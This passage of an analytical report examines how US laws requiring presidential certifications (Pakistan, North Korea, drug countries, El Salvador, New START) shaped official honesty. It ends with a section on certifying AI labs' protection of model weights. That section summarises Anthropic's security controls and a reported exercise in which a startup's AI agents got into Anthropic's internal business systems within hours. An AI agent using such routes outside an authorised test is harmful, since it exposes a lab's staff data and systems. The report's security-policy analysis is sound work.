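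India's and Pakistan's tests in May 1998 triggered a harsher law, the Glenn amendment, which Congress had rewritten in 1994. If any country other than the five recognized nuclear powers exploded a nuclear device, the President had to end most aid, arms sales, government credit and bank loans to it. Congress's definition covered a device whether "assembled or disassembled", which would have defeated Pakistan's old argument about unassembled parts. No president had used the law before, and Clinton applied it to each country within two days of its first test.

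Both governments had announced their tests, so American officials could not soften the finding. Those who wanted relief went to Congress. The Justice Department had reportedly concluded that the law barred government credit for farm exports. American wheat farmers wanted to bid for a Pakistani order of 365,000 metric tons, and Congress exempted farm credit from the ban on July 14, the day before bidding closed.

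In October 1998 Congress let the President waive most of the economic sanctions on India and Pakistan for one year. In October 1999 it removed the time limit and extended the authority to military sanctions. Grimmett notes that the authority also covered the Pressler amendment. To lift a military sanction, the President had to certify that keeping it would not serve national security, and the authority would lapse for either country if it tested another nuclear device. President George W. Bush used the authority for both countries on September 22, 2001, after the September 11 attacks, when the United States again needed Pakistan's help for a war in Afghanistan.

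### North Korea: the promises no president would vouch for

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze the reactor and plants that could supply it with plutonium. In return, an American-led consortium called the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) was to build two power reactors for North Korea and deliver 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. Congress paid the American share through spending laws that listed several conditions, and the President could certify some of them and waive others.

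A careful reader could learn a lot from which conditions President Clinton waived. In February 2000 he certified that North Korea was complying with all provisions of the Agreed Framework, but in the same document, which the legal news site JURIST posted, he waived the requirement to certify that North Korea was not seeking the ability to enrich uranium. That June he waived another condition, that North Korea had ended its nuclear weapons program, according to JURIST's *U.S. Contribution to the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*.

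In October 2002 the public learned that North Korea had a secret enrichment program (Congressional Research Service, 2003). The waiver had shown more than two and a half years earlier that the President would not certify North Korea's conduct on enrichment. But Congress could not tell from the waiver whether officials had evidence of enrichment or merely could not rule it out.

The certificate of compliance in the same document is harder to defend. North Korea had promised in the Agreed Framework to take steps to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. A president who doubted North Korea on enrichment therefore had reason to doubt its compliance with "all provisions".

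On March 20, 2002, the Bush administration announced that it would not certify North Korea's compliance. This was the first refusal since the 1994 agreement, according to Wagner's *Bush Challenges North Korean Adherence to Nuclear Freeze*. The administration did not accuse North Korea of a violation. The American broadcaster VOA reported that officials thought Pyongyang had not provided enough evidence to certify its compliance. In an April determination, the White House waived the conditions and released up to $95 million for KEDO.

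The refusal fit the evidence, since Washington knew too little to certify compliance and an accusation would have been premature. Inspectors did not know how much plutonium North Korea had produced before the freeze, and North Korea did not have to let them find out until the reactor project was well advanced.

Ari Fleischer, the White House spokesman, called the decision "a strong message" to North Korea, according to CBS News' *U.S. Doubts On North Korea Nukes*. Critics thought it would do harm even though the oil would continue. The Arms Control Association's *Bush Administration Undermines Efforts to Disarm North Korea* warned that it might make new talks less likely, and Carnegie Endowment (2002) expected it to increase criticism of the agreement. KEDO suspended the oil that November, but by then officials had disclosed the enrichment program, a much more serious problem than the missing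 certificate.

Bush used a waiver again in September 2003, when he found that giving KEDO up to $3.72 million for administrative expenses was "vital" to national security interests, according to the White House's *Presidential Determination Regarding Kedo Funding* (2003). The "vital" requirement does little to restrain a president if administrative expenses can meet it.

### Russia: an honest answer with no waiver

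From the early 1990s, the United States paid to dismantle Soviet nuclear, chemical and biological weapons through the Cooperative Threat Reduction program. Each year, before spending money in Russia, the executive branch had to certify that Russia was "committed to" several things, including complying with arms control agreements. Officials certified this for about a decade, while the State Department expressed doubts in its compliance reports about Russia's biological and chemical weapons. They could do both because a country can be committed to an agreement, at least on paper, without fully complying with it.

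In 2002 the Bush administration decided it could no longer certify Russia's commitment, because of those same doubts. The law had no waiver, so the Pentagon could not start new dismantlement projects. The penalty hurt the United States at least as much as Russia, because the United States wanted the weapons destroyed.

Congress supplied a temporary waiver that summer, and Bush used it on August 7 (White House, *Presidential Determination on Waiver of Restrictions on Assistance to Russia*, 2002). The waiver expired at the end of September, and new projects stopped again. Congress then authorized waivers for three more years, and in 2007 it repealed the conditions. It lost little information, since the compliance report already covered Russia's conduct in more detail.

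### Drug certificates in the 1990s

Under a 1986 law, the President had to judge the main drug-producing and drug-transit countries by March 1 each year. He could certify that a country had cooperated fully or taken adequate steps on its own, or he could continue aid because American "vital national interests" required it. If he did neither, the country lost most American aid, and the United States had to vote against development bank loans to it.

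Clinton refused to certify Colombia in 1996 and 1997. American officials believed that President Ernesto Samper's election campaign had taken millions of dollars from the Cali cartel, a cocaine-trafficking organization. But Colombia's police were working closely with American agents, and some died fighting traffickers. In 1998 Clinton still did not certify that Colombia had cooperated, but he used the waiver, which allowed the aid to continue.

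The penalty had mixed results. Colombia restored extradition in 1997, though only for future crimes. By American estimates, the land planted with coca grew from about 51,000 hectares in 1995 to 102,000 in 1998.

Mexico got gentler treatment, though the evidence against it was also bad. In February 1997 its government arrested its drug czar, General Jesús Gutiérrez Rebollo, for working with a leading trafficker. Barry McCaffrey, the American drug policy director, had recently praised the general's integrity. Ten days after the arrest became public, Clinton certified that Mexico had cooperated fully. He did so again in 1998, despite doubts from the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration.

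Clinton could have used the waiver for Mexico, as he did for Colombia in 1998. Mexico received little American aid, so the cutoff was probably a minor concern. A waiver would have preserved that aid, but Clinton would still have had to declare that a neighbor and major trading partner had failed. That would have embarrassed both governments, and Mexico's would have taken it as an insult.

### "Failed demonstrably"

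In 2002 Congress stopped requiring the President to certify that each country had cooperated. Instead, by September 15 each year, he names only those that "failed demonstrably" to make "substantial efforts" against drugs during the previous 12 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Colombia’s Antidrug Efforts and the “Failed Demonstrably” Designation*. Named countries lose certain aid unless the President finds the aid vital to the national interest. The change spares presidents the embarrassment of praising a country like Mexico, but Congress also learns less, because a country's absence from the list means only that the President did not find an obvious failure.

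The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination on Major Drug Transit or Major Illicit Drug Producing Countries* (2025) lists Afghanistan, Bolivia, Burma, Colombia and Venezuela as failing on drug control. President Trump declared American assistance to all of them except Afghanistan vital, so aid to those four could continue. He wrote that Colombian cocaine production had reached record levels, blamed the country's political leaders and praised its security forces.

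Trump also called China the world's largest source of the chemicals used to make illicit fentanyl, and accused it of failing to make "tangible, consequential reforms". But he did not put China on the list of failures. China receives very little aid, so the threat of losing it can't explain the omission. He had already imposed a tariff over fentanyl and may have preferred to bargain with the tariff. A member of Congress who read only the list would have missed one of the most serious accusations in the document.

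On September 15, 2026, Trump again named Colombia for failing demonstrably to fight drug trafficking, although he had backed its new president, his ally Abelardo de la Espriella, in the election. Alsema (2026) reports in *US maintains Colombia "failed demonstrably" in fighting drug trafficking* that Trump attributed the failure "solely" to the previous government and said he would consider lifting the designation if Colombia made progress. The timing partly supports this explanation, because de la Espriella had taken office only in August and the review covered a year.

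The designation did Colombia little harm. Ceballos (2026) reports in *Descertificación de Colombia por EE. UU. se mantiene excepción* that a waiver preserved economic and military aid. On the day Trump sent the determination to Congress, the State Department announced it was moving $52 million in military financing from four countries in Europe and the Middle East to Colombia, Panama, Peru and Ecuador, according to Lee (2026) in *US strips millions in military aid from Europe and Mideast*.

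Venezuela came off the list of failures, but the Spanish text reproduced in *Determinación Presidencial sobre países narcotraficantes* (Guarisma, 2026) still included it among the 23 major drug-producing or transit countries. American forces had captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and Trump cited growing cooperation from the interim government. In *US maintains Colombia “failed demonstrably” in fighting drugs*, Collins and Alsema (2026) found only one enforcement action in Trump's explanation, the killing of a gang leader with American help.

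Adam Isacson, an analyst at the Washington Office on Latin America, complained that Colombia had been "decertified" after its soldiers and police died fighting traffickers, while Venezuela, whose forces widely collude with them, was now "certified". The president doesn't actually certify countries under the 2002 law, and Venezuela only had to avoid a finding of demonstrable failure. Still, the different treatment of the two countries is hard to justify from the public evidence. Trump didn't need to clear Venezuela to keep aid available, because he could have kept it on the list and waived the penalty, as he had in 2025.

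### El Salvador: signing as the massacre came to light

In the early 1980s the United States was arming El Salvador's government against left-wing guerrillas, and Salvadoran soldiers and death squads were killing thousands of civilians. Congress required the President to certify every 180 days, as a condition of military aid, that the government was making "a concerted and significant effort" to respect human rights and was "achieving substantial control" over its armed forces. He also had to certify progress on land reform and a commitment to free elections, and the law did not let him waive any of these conditions.

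Reagan signed the first certificate on January 28, 1982, the day after the New York Times and the Washington Post reported that Salvadoran soldiers had killed hundreds of villagers in and around El Mozote in December 1981. The United States had trained the unit responsible, the Atlacatl Battalion. Reporters from both papers had visited the area and interviewed a survivor, Rufina Amaya.

Two American officials, Todd Greentree of the embassy and Major John McKay, went to investigate on January 30. They flew over the area and spoke to refugees, but their Salvadoran escort would not take them all the way to El Mozote. The embassy's cable reported that civilians had died, but that no evidence confirmed a systematic massacre. On February 2, Thomas Enders, the assistant secretary of state for the region, repeated that conclusion to a House subcommittee. He also questioned the reported death tolls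 of 733 and 926, because he thought only about 300 people had lived in El Mozote.

Greentree later told the journalist Mark Danner that he had come away believing there had probably been a massacre. McKay told Danner that they had not wanted to find that something horrible had happened. In 1992 forensic scientists dug up the remains of at least 143 people in one small building beside the church, nearly all of them children. A United Nations truth commission confirmed the massacre the following year, and a Salvadoran government register later listed nearly a thousand victims.

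Enders did not tell the members of Congress who heard his testimony that the two investigators had never reached the village, so they would reasonably have thought that the embassy had checked the story and found it doubtful. He could have defended the cable as literally accurate, since the two men had not found proof.

It is hard to say how much the certificate caused this. The investigators made their trip after Reagan had signed, so their cable could only help defend his decision. The administration also wanted to win the war and would have disliked the story whatever the law required. But admitting that an American-trained battalion had massacred a village would have made it very hard to sign the next certificate, due in July, and without one the military aid would have stopped.

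Reagan signed three more certificates, the last in July 1983. That November he blocked a bill to extend the requirement. Congress instead tried a narrower condition that anyone could see had been met. It withheld 30 percent of that year's military aid until a Salvadoran court reached a verdict on the soldiers accused of murdering four American churchwomen in 1980. A jury convicted five national guardsmen in May 1984.

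### Did the waivers keep presidents honest?

Clinton thought automatic penalties encouraged dishonesty. In April 1998, two months after certifying Mexico, he told visiting evangelical leaders that such laws put "enormous pressure on whoever is in the executive branch to fudge" the facts. He had a motive to say this, because he was arguing against a bill to punish religious persecution and presidents generally want more discretion. But he was also admitting a fault in his own branch, which makes the remark more believable.

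The cases mostly support him. Presidents admitted Pakistani smuggling in 1988, doubts about North Korea in 2000 and 2002, and Colombia's failures in 1998, 2025 and 2026, each time with a waiver available. Without a waiver, Bush signed his doubtful 1989 certificate on Pakistan, and Reagan certified El Salvador four times. Russia in 2002 is an exception, because the administration refused to certify even though it did not yet have a waiver. Mexico and Venezuela show that presidents may rate a friendly government better than it deserves even when a waiver would protect the aid.

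Waivers also weakened these laws. North Korea kept receiving oil after the 2002 refusal to certify, and Colombia's designation in 2026 did not stop further military funding. But a law without a waiver is no stronger if the President signs anyway. El Salvador kept its military aid throughout the certification period, and the assurances Congress received were worth very little.

Pakistan's case is the best argument against waivers. A waiver would have let President Bush tell Congress the truth about the country's bomb cores in 1990 and continue the aid. But if fear of losing the aid had delayed the cores, Pakistan might have made them years earlier had a waiver been available.

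## What makes a signature believable

A waiver makes it easier for a president to be honest, but a reader still has to judge how likely a certificate is to be true. That depends on how many of the subjects under review meet the standard and how often the signer would certify one that doesn't.

### How much a certificate tells

Suppose an official has to judge 1,000 subjects, such as countries or companies, and 300 of them meet the standard. (These figures are invented.) The official certifies 95 percent of those 300, or 285. Because some of the evidence is misleading, the official also certifies 10 percent of the other 700, or 70. Of the 355 certificates, 285 are correct, so a certified subject has about an 80 percent chance of meeting the standard.

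Now suppose the official comes under pressure to sign and passes 60 percent of the subjects that fail, or 420. There are now 705 certificates, and still only 285 are true. The chance falls to 40 percent, which is not much better than the 30 percent a reader would have guessed with no certificate at all. The general formula is:

*chance = p × t ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)*

Here *p* is the share of subjects that meet the standard, *t* is the share of those that the official passes, and *f* is the share of subjects not meeting the standard that the official passes. Pressure to sign raises *f*, and most checks on a signer are meant to keep it low.

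Pressure does much less damage to a refusal. The official who passes 60 percent of the failures still refuses 295 subjects, and only 15 of those meet the standard, so a refusal means a 95 percent chance that the condition has failed. An official who dislikes certifying produces the opposite pattern. Suppose this official passes only 40 percent of the subjects that meet the standard and 2 percent of the rest:

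| Signer | Chance the standard is met after a certificate | Chance it is met after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 2% |
| Eager to sign | 40% | 5% |
| Reluctant to sign | 90% | 21% |

A judgment is more informative when it goes against the signer's interest. Bush wanted to keep aiding Pakistan, so his refusal to certify in 1990 was strong evidence that something had changed there. Trump wanted to leave the Iran deal, so his administration's two certifications in 2017 were better evidence of Iran's conduct than his refusal to certify that October.

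But the reader has to be right about what the signer wants. Someone who thinks Washington had no more use for Pakistan by 1990 will find Bush's refusal to certify convenient and therefore less convincing. Outsiders also never know *f* for a real official, so they can only look at what stood in the way of a bad signature.

### A second agency: Cuba's "effort"

If a second official also has to agree, a false statement is certified only when both officials approve it. In the invented example, suppose a second reviewer checks each subject independently and is as accurate as the careful signer. The reviewer would approve only 42 of the eager signer's 420 false certificates, and the chance that a certificate is true would again be about 87 percent. But if the second reviewer relies on the same evidence and makes the same mistakes, the chance stays at 40 percent.

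The intelligence chief must concur in the compliance report, and the finding on Cuba shows how much a second opinion can affect a finding. In early 2002 John Bolton, then the under secretary of state for arms control, drafted a speech for the Heritage Foundation that accused Cuba of having "a developmental offensive biological weapons program", according to the Arms Control Association's *Bolton Hearings Highlight Internal Differences on Cuba's Biological Weapons*. Bolton had relied heavily on a CIA document and had not fully considered the views of the State Department's own intelligence bureau (INR).

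Christian Westermann, INR's analyst for chemical and biological weapons, clashed with Bolton over clearing the text. At least one of his objections was about policy. The draft called for international inspections in Cuba, but the administration had recently rejected a protocol that would have provided for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Officials also doubted that inspectors could settle the question, and the State Department's spokesman thought they would add only "limited value", the Arms Control Association reported at the time.

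In his May speech, Bolton accused Cuba of having "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort". Carl Ford, the head of INR, later explained to senators why the word "effort" mattered. A weapons program would have test sites, production plants and specialized military units, while an "effort" meant only some of the research needed to make a weapon. Ford had used very similar language in the Senate that March, so INR, the bureau that had objected, largely got its own wording.

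The dispute became public in 2005, when President George W. Bush nominated Bolton as ambassador to the United Nations. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Nomination of John R. Bolton to Be U.S. Representative* (2005), the Republican majority found no evidence that he had tried to manipulate intelligence. Westermann had kept his job, and the majority treated the quarrel as procedural because Carl Ford's complaint was that Bolton should not have confronted the analyst directly. Bolton had also asked the CIA to reassign its senior analyst for Latin America, who, speaking to members of Congress, had criticized one of Bolton's speeches. The agency backed the analyst, but he still felt that his career had suffered.

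The committee's majority was defending its own president's nominee, and all eight Democrats voted against him. But the draft and the speech show that clearance worked in this case, because Bolton gave up the stronger claim. We can't tell from them whether the row led the next analyst to soften an objection or not write one at all.

The check looks weaker in the later compliance reports. In June 2003 the State Department repeated the claim about an "effort" and added that the convention prohibited such efforts, which turned a carefully limited phrase into an accusation of illegal conduct. By September 2004 the intelligence agencies had unanimously concluded that it was unclear whether Cuba had a biological weapons effort or had ever had one, but policy officials still thought the 2003 finding was right. In 2005 the department printed both positions: "some" believed Cuba had an effort and "others"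 thought it unclear. All agreed that Cuba had the technical ability. In the August 2011 edition, the department reported that the information available through 2010 did not indicate any prohibited activity.

State acknowledged in 2005 that the two camps were reading the same body of reporting. The law already required the intelligence chief's concurrence in 2003, but the report still included a finding that the agencies would soon decline to support. The argument over "program" and "effort" was about how to describe the evidence, but the bigger problem was that the evidence was poor. Bolton later acknowledged that some of it came from sources of "questionable access, reliability, and motivation", and a second agency that relies on the same bad sources does not provide an independent check.

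The split finding of 2005 is awkward to read, but it gave Congress more information than a compromise would have, because it showed that policymakers were more certain of Cuba's guilt than the analysts were.

### An insider who objects: Richard Barlow

Analysts who know the evidence can also tell Congress that an official judgment is wrong. Richard Barlow joined the CIA in 1985, where he tracked Pakistan's attempts to buy nuclear equipment and supplied information for the Pressler certificates. He had already told Congress once that an official judgment was wrong before he objected, in 1989, to what it was hearing about Pakistan's F-16s.

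On July 22, 1987, General David Einsel, the CIA director's adviser on nuclear proliferation, briefed a House subcommittee in secret on Pakistan. Barlow thought several of his answers were wrong and contradicted him in front of the members. Charles Burke, one of Barlow's superiors, was in the room and agreed with him. Burke later testified that he did not think the error was accidental.

Barlow's immediate supervisor then took him off Pakistan. Burke denied that this was a punishment. He said the two managers were frustrated that their office's views on Pakistan were having no effect, and had decided that Barlow was wasting his time concentrating on them. If that is true, it clears the managers but makes the certificates look worse, because the people supplying the evidence had concluded that it was being ignored.

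In January 1989 Barlow moved to a probationary job at the Pentagon. That July the CIA briefed the House subcommittee on Pakistan again. Barlow wasn't there, but a State Department lawyer's account made him suspect the answers had been misleading or incomplete. He told his supervisor, Gerald Brubaker, and later said he would "straighten out" two congressional staff members. Brubaker ordered him not to. In early August Barlow objected to the F-16 testimony, and on August 4 Brubaker gave him notice of dismissal. Four days later the Pentagon suspended his top secret clearance. Barlow gave up the post before the dismissal took effect, worked on temporary assignments, and left the department in 1992.

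Officials investigated the case for more than a decade. The inspectors general of the Pentagon, the CIA and the State Department concluded jointly in 1993 that the dismissal was not a reprisal, although factors missing from the notice had "clearly played a substantial role". The State Department's inspector general, Sherman Funk, withdrew his approval of that conclusion. A later review by Congress's auditors, GAO's *Inspectors General* (1997), found that the investigators' report and files did not fully support the conclusion.

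The Senate also asked the Court of Federal Claims to examine the case. In *Barlow v. United States* (2002), the hearing officer, Bruggink, concluded that Barlow would have lost the job anyway. Brubaker had wanted him out since April 1989, three months before the disputed briefing, and noted then that the office "can release within 1 year". But Bruggink also accepted that Einsel's 1987 testimony, which the government's lawyers did not try to defend, was "materially incorrect", though the CIA later corrected it in writing.

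| Review | What Congress had heard | Why Barlow lost his job |
|---|---|---|
| CIA inspector general, 1991 | Not misleading in 1987 or 1989 | Not the main subject |
| State inspector general, 1992 | No misleading testimony by State officials | Funk wrote separately that Barlow had suffered for voicing unpopular views |
| Joint inspectors general, 1993 | Not the main subject | Poor performance, not reprisal |
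| GAO, 1997 | Not the main subject | Evidence did not fully support the 1993 conclusion |
| Bruggink, 2002 | Wrong in 1987, truthful in 1989 | Performance and a clash of personalities |

Bruggink heard witnesses under oath, but there were large gaps in the evidence available to him. The CIA and the National Security Agency had invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a court, and he could not read the transcript of the 1989 briefing. He judged the briefing truthful by relying on the people who had given it or watched it. Brubaker had died before the trial. A private memo Brubaker wrote on August 3 also counts against the government. It cited Barlow's plan to contact the congressional staff as a reason for firing him, but Brubaker left that reason out of the notice he handed over the next day.

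The Federation of American Scientists sides with Barlow, maintaining that later evidence bore out his claims about Pakistani smuggling and official attempts to conceal it. His 1987 objection deserves that defense because he knew the facts and heard the testimony, and a respected superior confirmed the error even though doing so somewhat damaged his own agency's reputation. Barlow's objection to the July 1989 briefing was weaker because he relied on someone else's account, and people who had been there told him he was wrong.

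Even a truthful briefing could leave Congress poorly informed. In July 1989, the CIA's main witness could not share some information with members who lacked permission to hear it. Representative Stephen Solarz, who chaired the subcommittee, also sat on the intelligence committee and seems to have asked about things he had learned there. The witness answered so haltingly that Solarz thought he was evading the questions. The CIA promised to send more information afterward.

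Bruggink read the whistleblower law as not protecting an employee who gave secret information to congressional staff without authorization, even if the staff had clearances. Barlow could therefore take his evidence to Congress only with the permission of the executive branch, whose testimony he was disputing. Under such rules, Congress can't assume that the analysts agree just because it hears no dissent.

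Westermann fared better than Barlow, partly because of where he worked. Bolton had to clear his speech with the intelligence agencies, and Westermann had the support of the head of his bureau. Barlow was on probation in an office whose acting director disliked him, and nobody needed his approval.

### Russian warheads after inspections stopped

Others can check a signed judgment against evidence from outside the government that the signer does not control, as they could in 2017 with the IAEA's reports on Iran. The New START inspections of Russian missile bases improved Washington's knowledge but gave the public no independent evidence, because the inspectors were American officials.

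When the Senate approved New START in December 2010, it required a report on Russian compliance by January 31 each year. The executive had to certify that Russia was complying or discuss any noncompliance in detail. This requirement was better designed than the Iran certificate, because the executive had to give reasons if it declined to certify.

The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Each bomber counted as one warhead, and each missile counted as the number of reentry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) mounted on it. Twice a year Russia declared its totals, including a figure for each missile base and submarine base. During an inspection, the Russians stated how many reentry vehicles each missile at the base carried, and the Americans picked one missile to check. They could check up to ten missiles a year this way. Russia also notified Washington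 when, for instance, a missile went into storage and its warheads no longer counted.

Russia refused to allow inspections in 2022 and stopped the declarations and notifications in February 2023. American satellites could still watch bases and submarines, but they couldn't easily see how many warheads were inside a missile's nose.

The effect on the yearly report was gradual. Russia had declared 1,474 deployed warheads in March 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. In its report on 2022, State could not determine that Russia had stayed within the 1,550-warhead limit all year. It still judged that Russia was probably below the limit at the end of the year and that any earlier excess was not militarily significant, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Arms Control Association pointed out that State had raised a concern but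 had not determined that Russia was noncompliant.

By 2024 Washington had gone a full year without Russian declarations. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department refused to certify Russian compliance because Russia was clearly violating its inspection and data obligations. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. But it thought Russia was probably close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times.

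Without inspections, the United States could still rule out a big Russian buildup, but it could not determine whether Russia was within the legal limit, because Russia was so near it. Suppose, hypothetically, that American estimates could be off by 50 warheads either way. An official could confidently certify compliance if the estimate were 1,200, but an estimate of 1,530 would be too close to the limit to certify honestly.

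State also included two admissions that make its judgment more believable. It conceded that inspections and declarations would not have removed all the uncertainty about 2024, and it did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security interests. An official who wanted to frighten the Senate would have left those out, and an official determined to protect the treaty would probably not have reported that Russia may have exceeded the treaty's limit.

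New START expired in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that Moscow had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but without verification. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* cites an outside estimate from 2025 of about 1,718 deployed Russian warheads. That figure does not prove that Russia broke the limit, because an estimate of actual weapons may not follow the treaty's rule of counting each bomber as one warhead.

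### Letters that nobody may edit

Every year a small group of scientists and a military commander must judge whether American nuclear weapons still work. The United States has not exploded one since 1992, so they rely on inspections of aging weapons, old test data, computer models and laboratory experiments. Congress designed the process so that their judgments would pass through their political superiors unchanged.

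The rules were in section 2525 of title 50 until Congress moved them in 2025, and they now appear in the U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*. The heads of the three national security laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and the commander of U.S. Strategic Command each assess the weapon types for which they are responsible. Their findings then move up in stages:

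1. By December 1, each of them sends a written report to the Secretary of Energy or the Secretary of Defense, and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the two departments' work on the weapons.
2. By February 1, the two secretaries send every report to the President "without change". They may add comments and conclusions of their own.
3. By March 15, the President forwards everything to Congress, again with any comments.
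4. If the President misses that date, the laboratory heads and the commander must brief the defense committees themselves by March 30.

The secretaries and the President can disagree with a report, but they can't rewrite it or negotiate a vaguer joint text. If the Pressler amendment had worked this way, Congress would have received Kenneth Adelman's doubts about Pakistan's uranium in 1986 along with Reagan's certification.

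The law also requires the authors to answer questions they might prefer to avoid. They must state whether an underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve any problem and, if so, name the test and explain why nothing else would work. They must list separately any tests that would be useful but not necessary, which makes it harder to present a useful test as a necessary one. They must also identify anything that limits their ability to assess the weapons accurately.

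Each laboratory head must also appoint a "red team" of experts to challenge the laboratory's conclusions. The team must include people from both of the other laboratories. The head must then summarize and discuss the team's findings in the report.

The red team reports to the laboratory head whose work it is challenging, which weakens this check. Congress is entitled to the head's "concise summary" of the criticism, but not to the criticism itself. The law describes a tougher review, in which experts from a rival laboratory get all the surveillance and test data and run their own calculations and experiments. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons chief "may" set up such teams but doesn't have to.

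The signers also have a stake in the results, because their laboratories designed the weapons they assess and depend on the stockpile for their budgets. A director might play down a flaw to protect the laboratory's reputation or exaggerate one to win money for repairs, and it is hard to say which temptation is stronger. Outsiders can't look for signs of either, because the law requires everything sent to the President and Congress to be classified. Scientists compared the Soviet yield estimates with a full nuclear explosion in 1988, but no one has been able to do the same for these assessments.

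Unedited letters from the experts make it harder for a president to hide a disagreement with them. If a president wanted to resume underground testing and said the weapons required it, Congress would already have the laboratory heads' own answers on whether they did. Such letters would not have prevented the mistake about Cuba, because the intelligence bureau's own chief had vouched for the "effort".

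## What a government certificate of AI lab security could say

No American official has to send Congress a letter about an AI company like those the weapons laboratories write. As of early December 2026, no federal law appears to require the executive branch to certify that a developer can keep foreign spies from copying its model weights. An official who wanted to certify this would have to start with the companies' own statements, a few outside reviews that mostly cover other risks, and contracting rules that the Pentagon is still writing.

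### What developers claim and who has checked

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published enough about its security to show where a certifier would begin. When it adopted stricter protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls. Two people have to approve access to the model weights, staff computers run only approved software, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, limiting the transfer speed gives the company more time to notice a theft.

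Anthropic designed these controls mainly to stop skilled attackers who don't work for a government. That was still its aim in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report the company published that month. The protections cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws. A government would most like to certify that a lab can stop these last attackers, but Anthropic wrote that no leading developer, including itself, could do so yet.

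The August report lists ten controls on the weights. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which, so an outside reader can't tell whether the two-person rule, for instance, has exceptions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February lists an appendix on weight security and another that the company withheld completely. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a list of exceptions would help an attacker.

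Outsiders have checked less than a reader might assume from the number of reviews. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a full outside review only when a risk report covers models that can automate AI research and omits so much that a public reader couldn't judge its conclusions. About once a year, a separate third-party review covers whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review at any time. It had not asked for one of the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

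METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read non-public material for its review of the February report and published its disagreements. This shows that a developer can let outsiders read its secrets and criticize it publicly. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is about the automation of research, so it is no evidence that the weights are secure.

### What the law requires so far

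Congress has dealt with AI security mainly through the yearly defense authorization act, and mainly to protect the Pentagon as a customer. Section 1513 of the fiscal year 2026 act requires cyber and physical security standards to reduce the risks the Pentagon runs by adopting AI. According to Lawfare, these standards will become requirements in the relevant contracts. The act also directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to develop security guidance.

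Section 1512 also requires the Pentagon to write a policy on the security of its own AI and to report on threats and defenses by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. Under section 1533, a Pentagon team has until June 2027 to finish a framework for assessing AI models. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) lists security requirements among the framework's contents.

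None of these provisions appears to require an official to sign a judgment about a named company. The contract standards come closest, but they don't apply to a developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon.

The administration's AI Action Plan assigns related work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that works with developers on testing their models. The plan asks CAISI, the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the government's standards institute, NIST, to refine the Pentagon's rules on responsible AI and to issue an intelligence community standard on AI assurance, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025). Assurance work largely concerns how a model performs, and a spy could still copy a model that passes every performance test.

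S. 4656, a bill in the U.S. Congress, covers contractors that supply frontier models (the most capable ones) and counts the theft of model weights as a "covered incident". An amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 would have the Pentagon prepare strategies to protect weights from "highly resourced adversaries, including nation-states". LawAI, a legal research group, found provisions on AI procurement and adversaries' AI in the drafts of the 2027 defense act.

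Lawmakers still propose new certification requirements. A Senate Armed Services Committee bill would forbid reducing the American military posture in Korea until the Secretary of Defense certifies that the reduction is in the national interest. It would also require an independent risk assessment from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and two commanders. An AI law could require both a certificate and an independent assessment, so that Congress would also hear from people who had not signed the certificate.

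State and European laws mostly require developers to describe their own security. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but as enacted, the law counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer would probably not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had quietly copied its model.

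The European Union's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most powerful general-purpose models. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers must state which attackers their security should stop, a more useful description than "adequate". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, has separate sections on security measures and on independent outside assessors.

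### Twelve hours in the business software

On October 26, 2026, a months-old startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the agents exploited ordinary sales, hiring and IT software from outside vendors. Cathedral was working under a program in which Anthropic invites researchers to look for flaws. Its agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of business systems, but said the startup never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights.

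Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security tools. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies are paying it. Anthropic needs to reassure its customers. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security risk and of not disclosing everything it had done.

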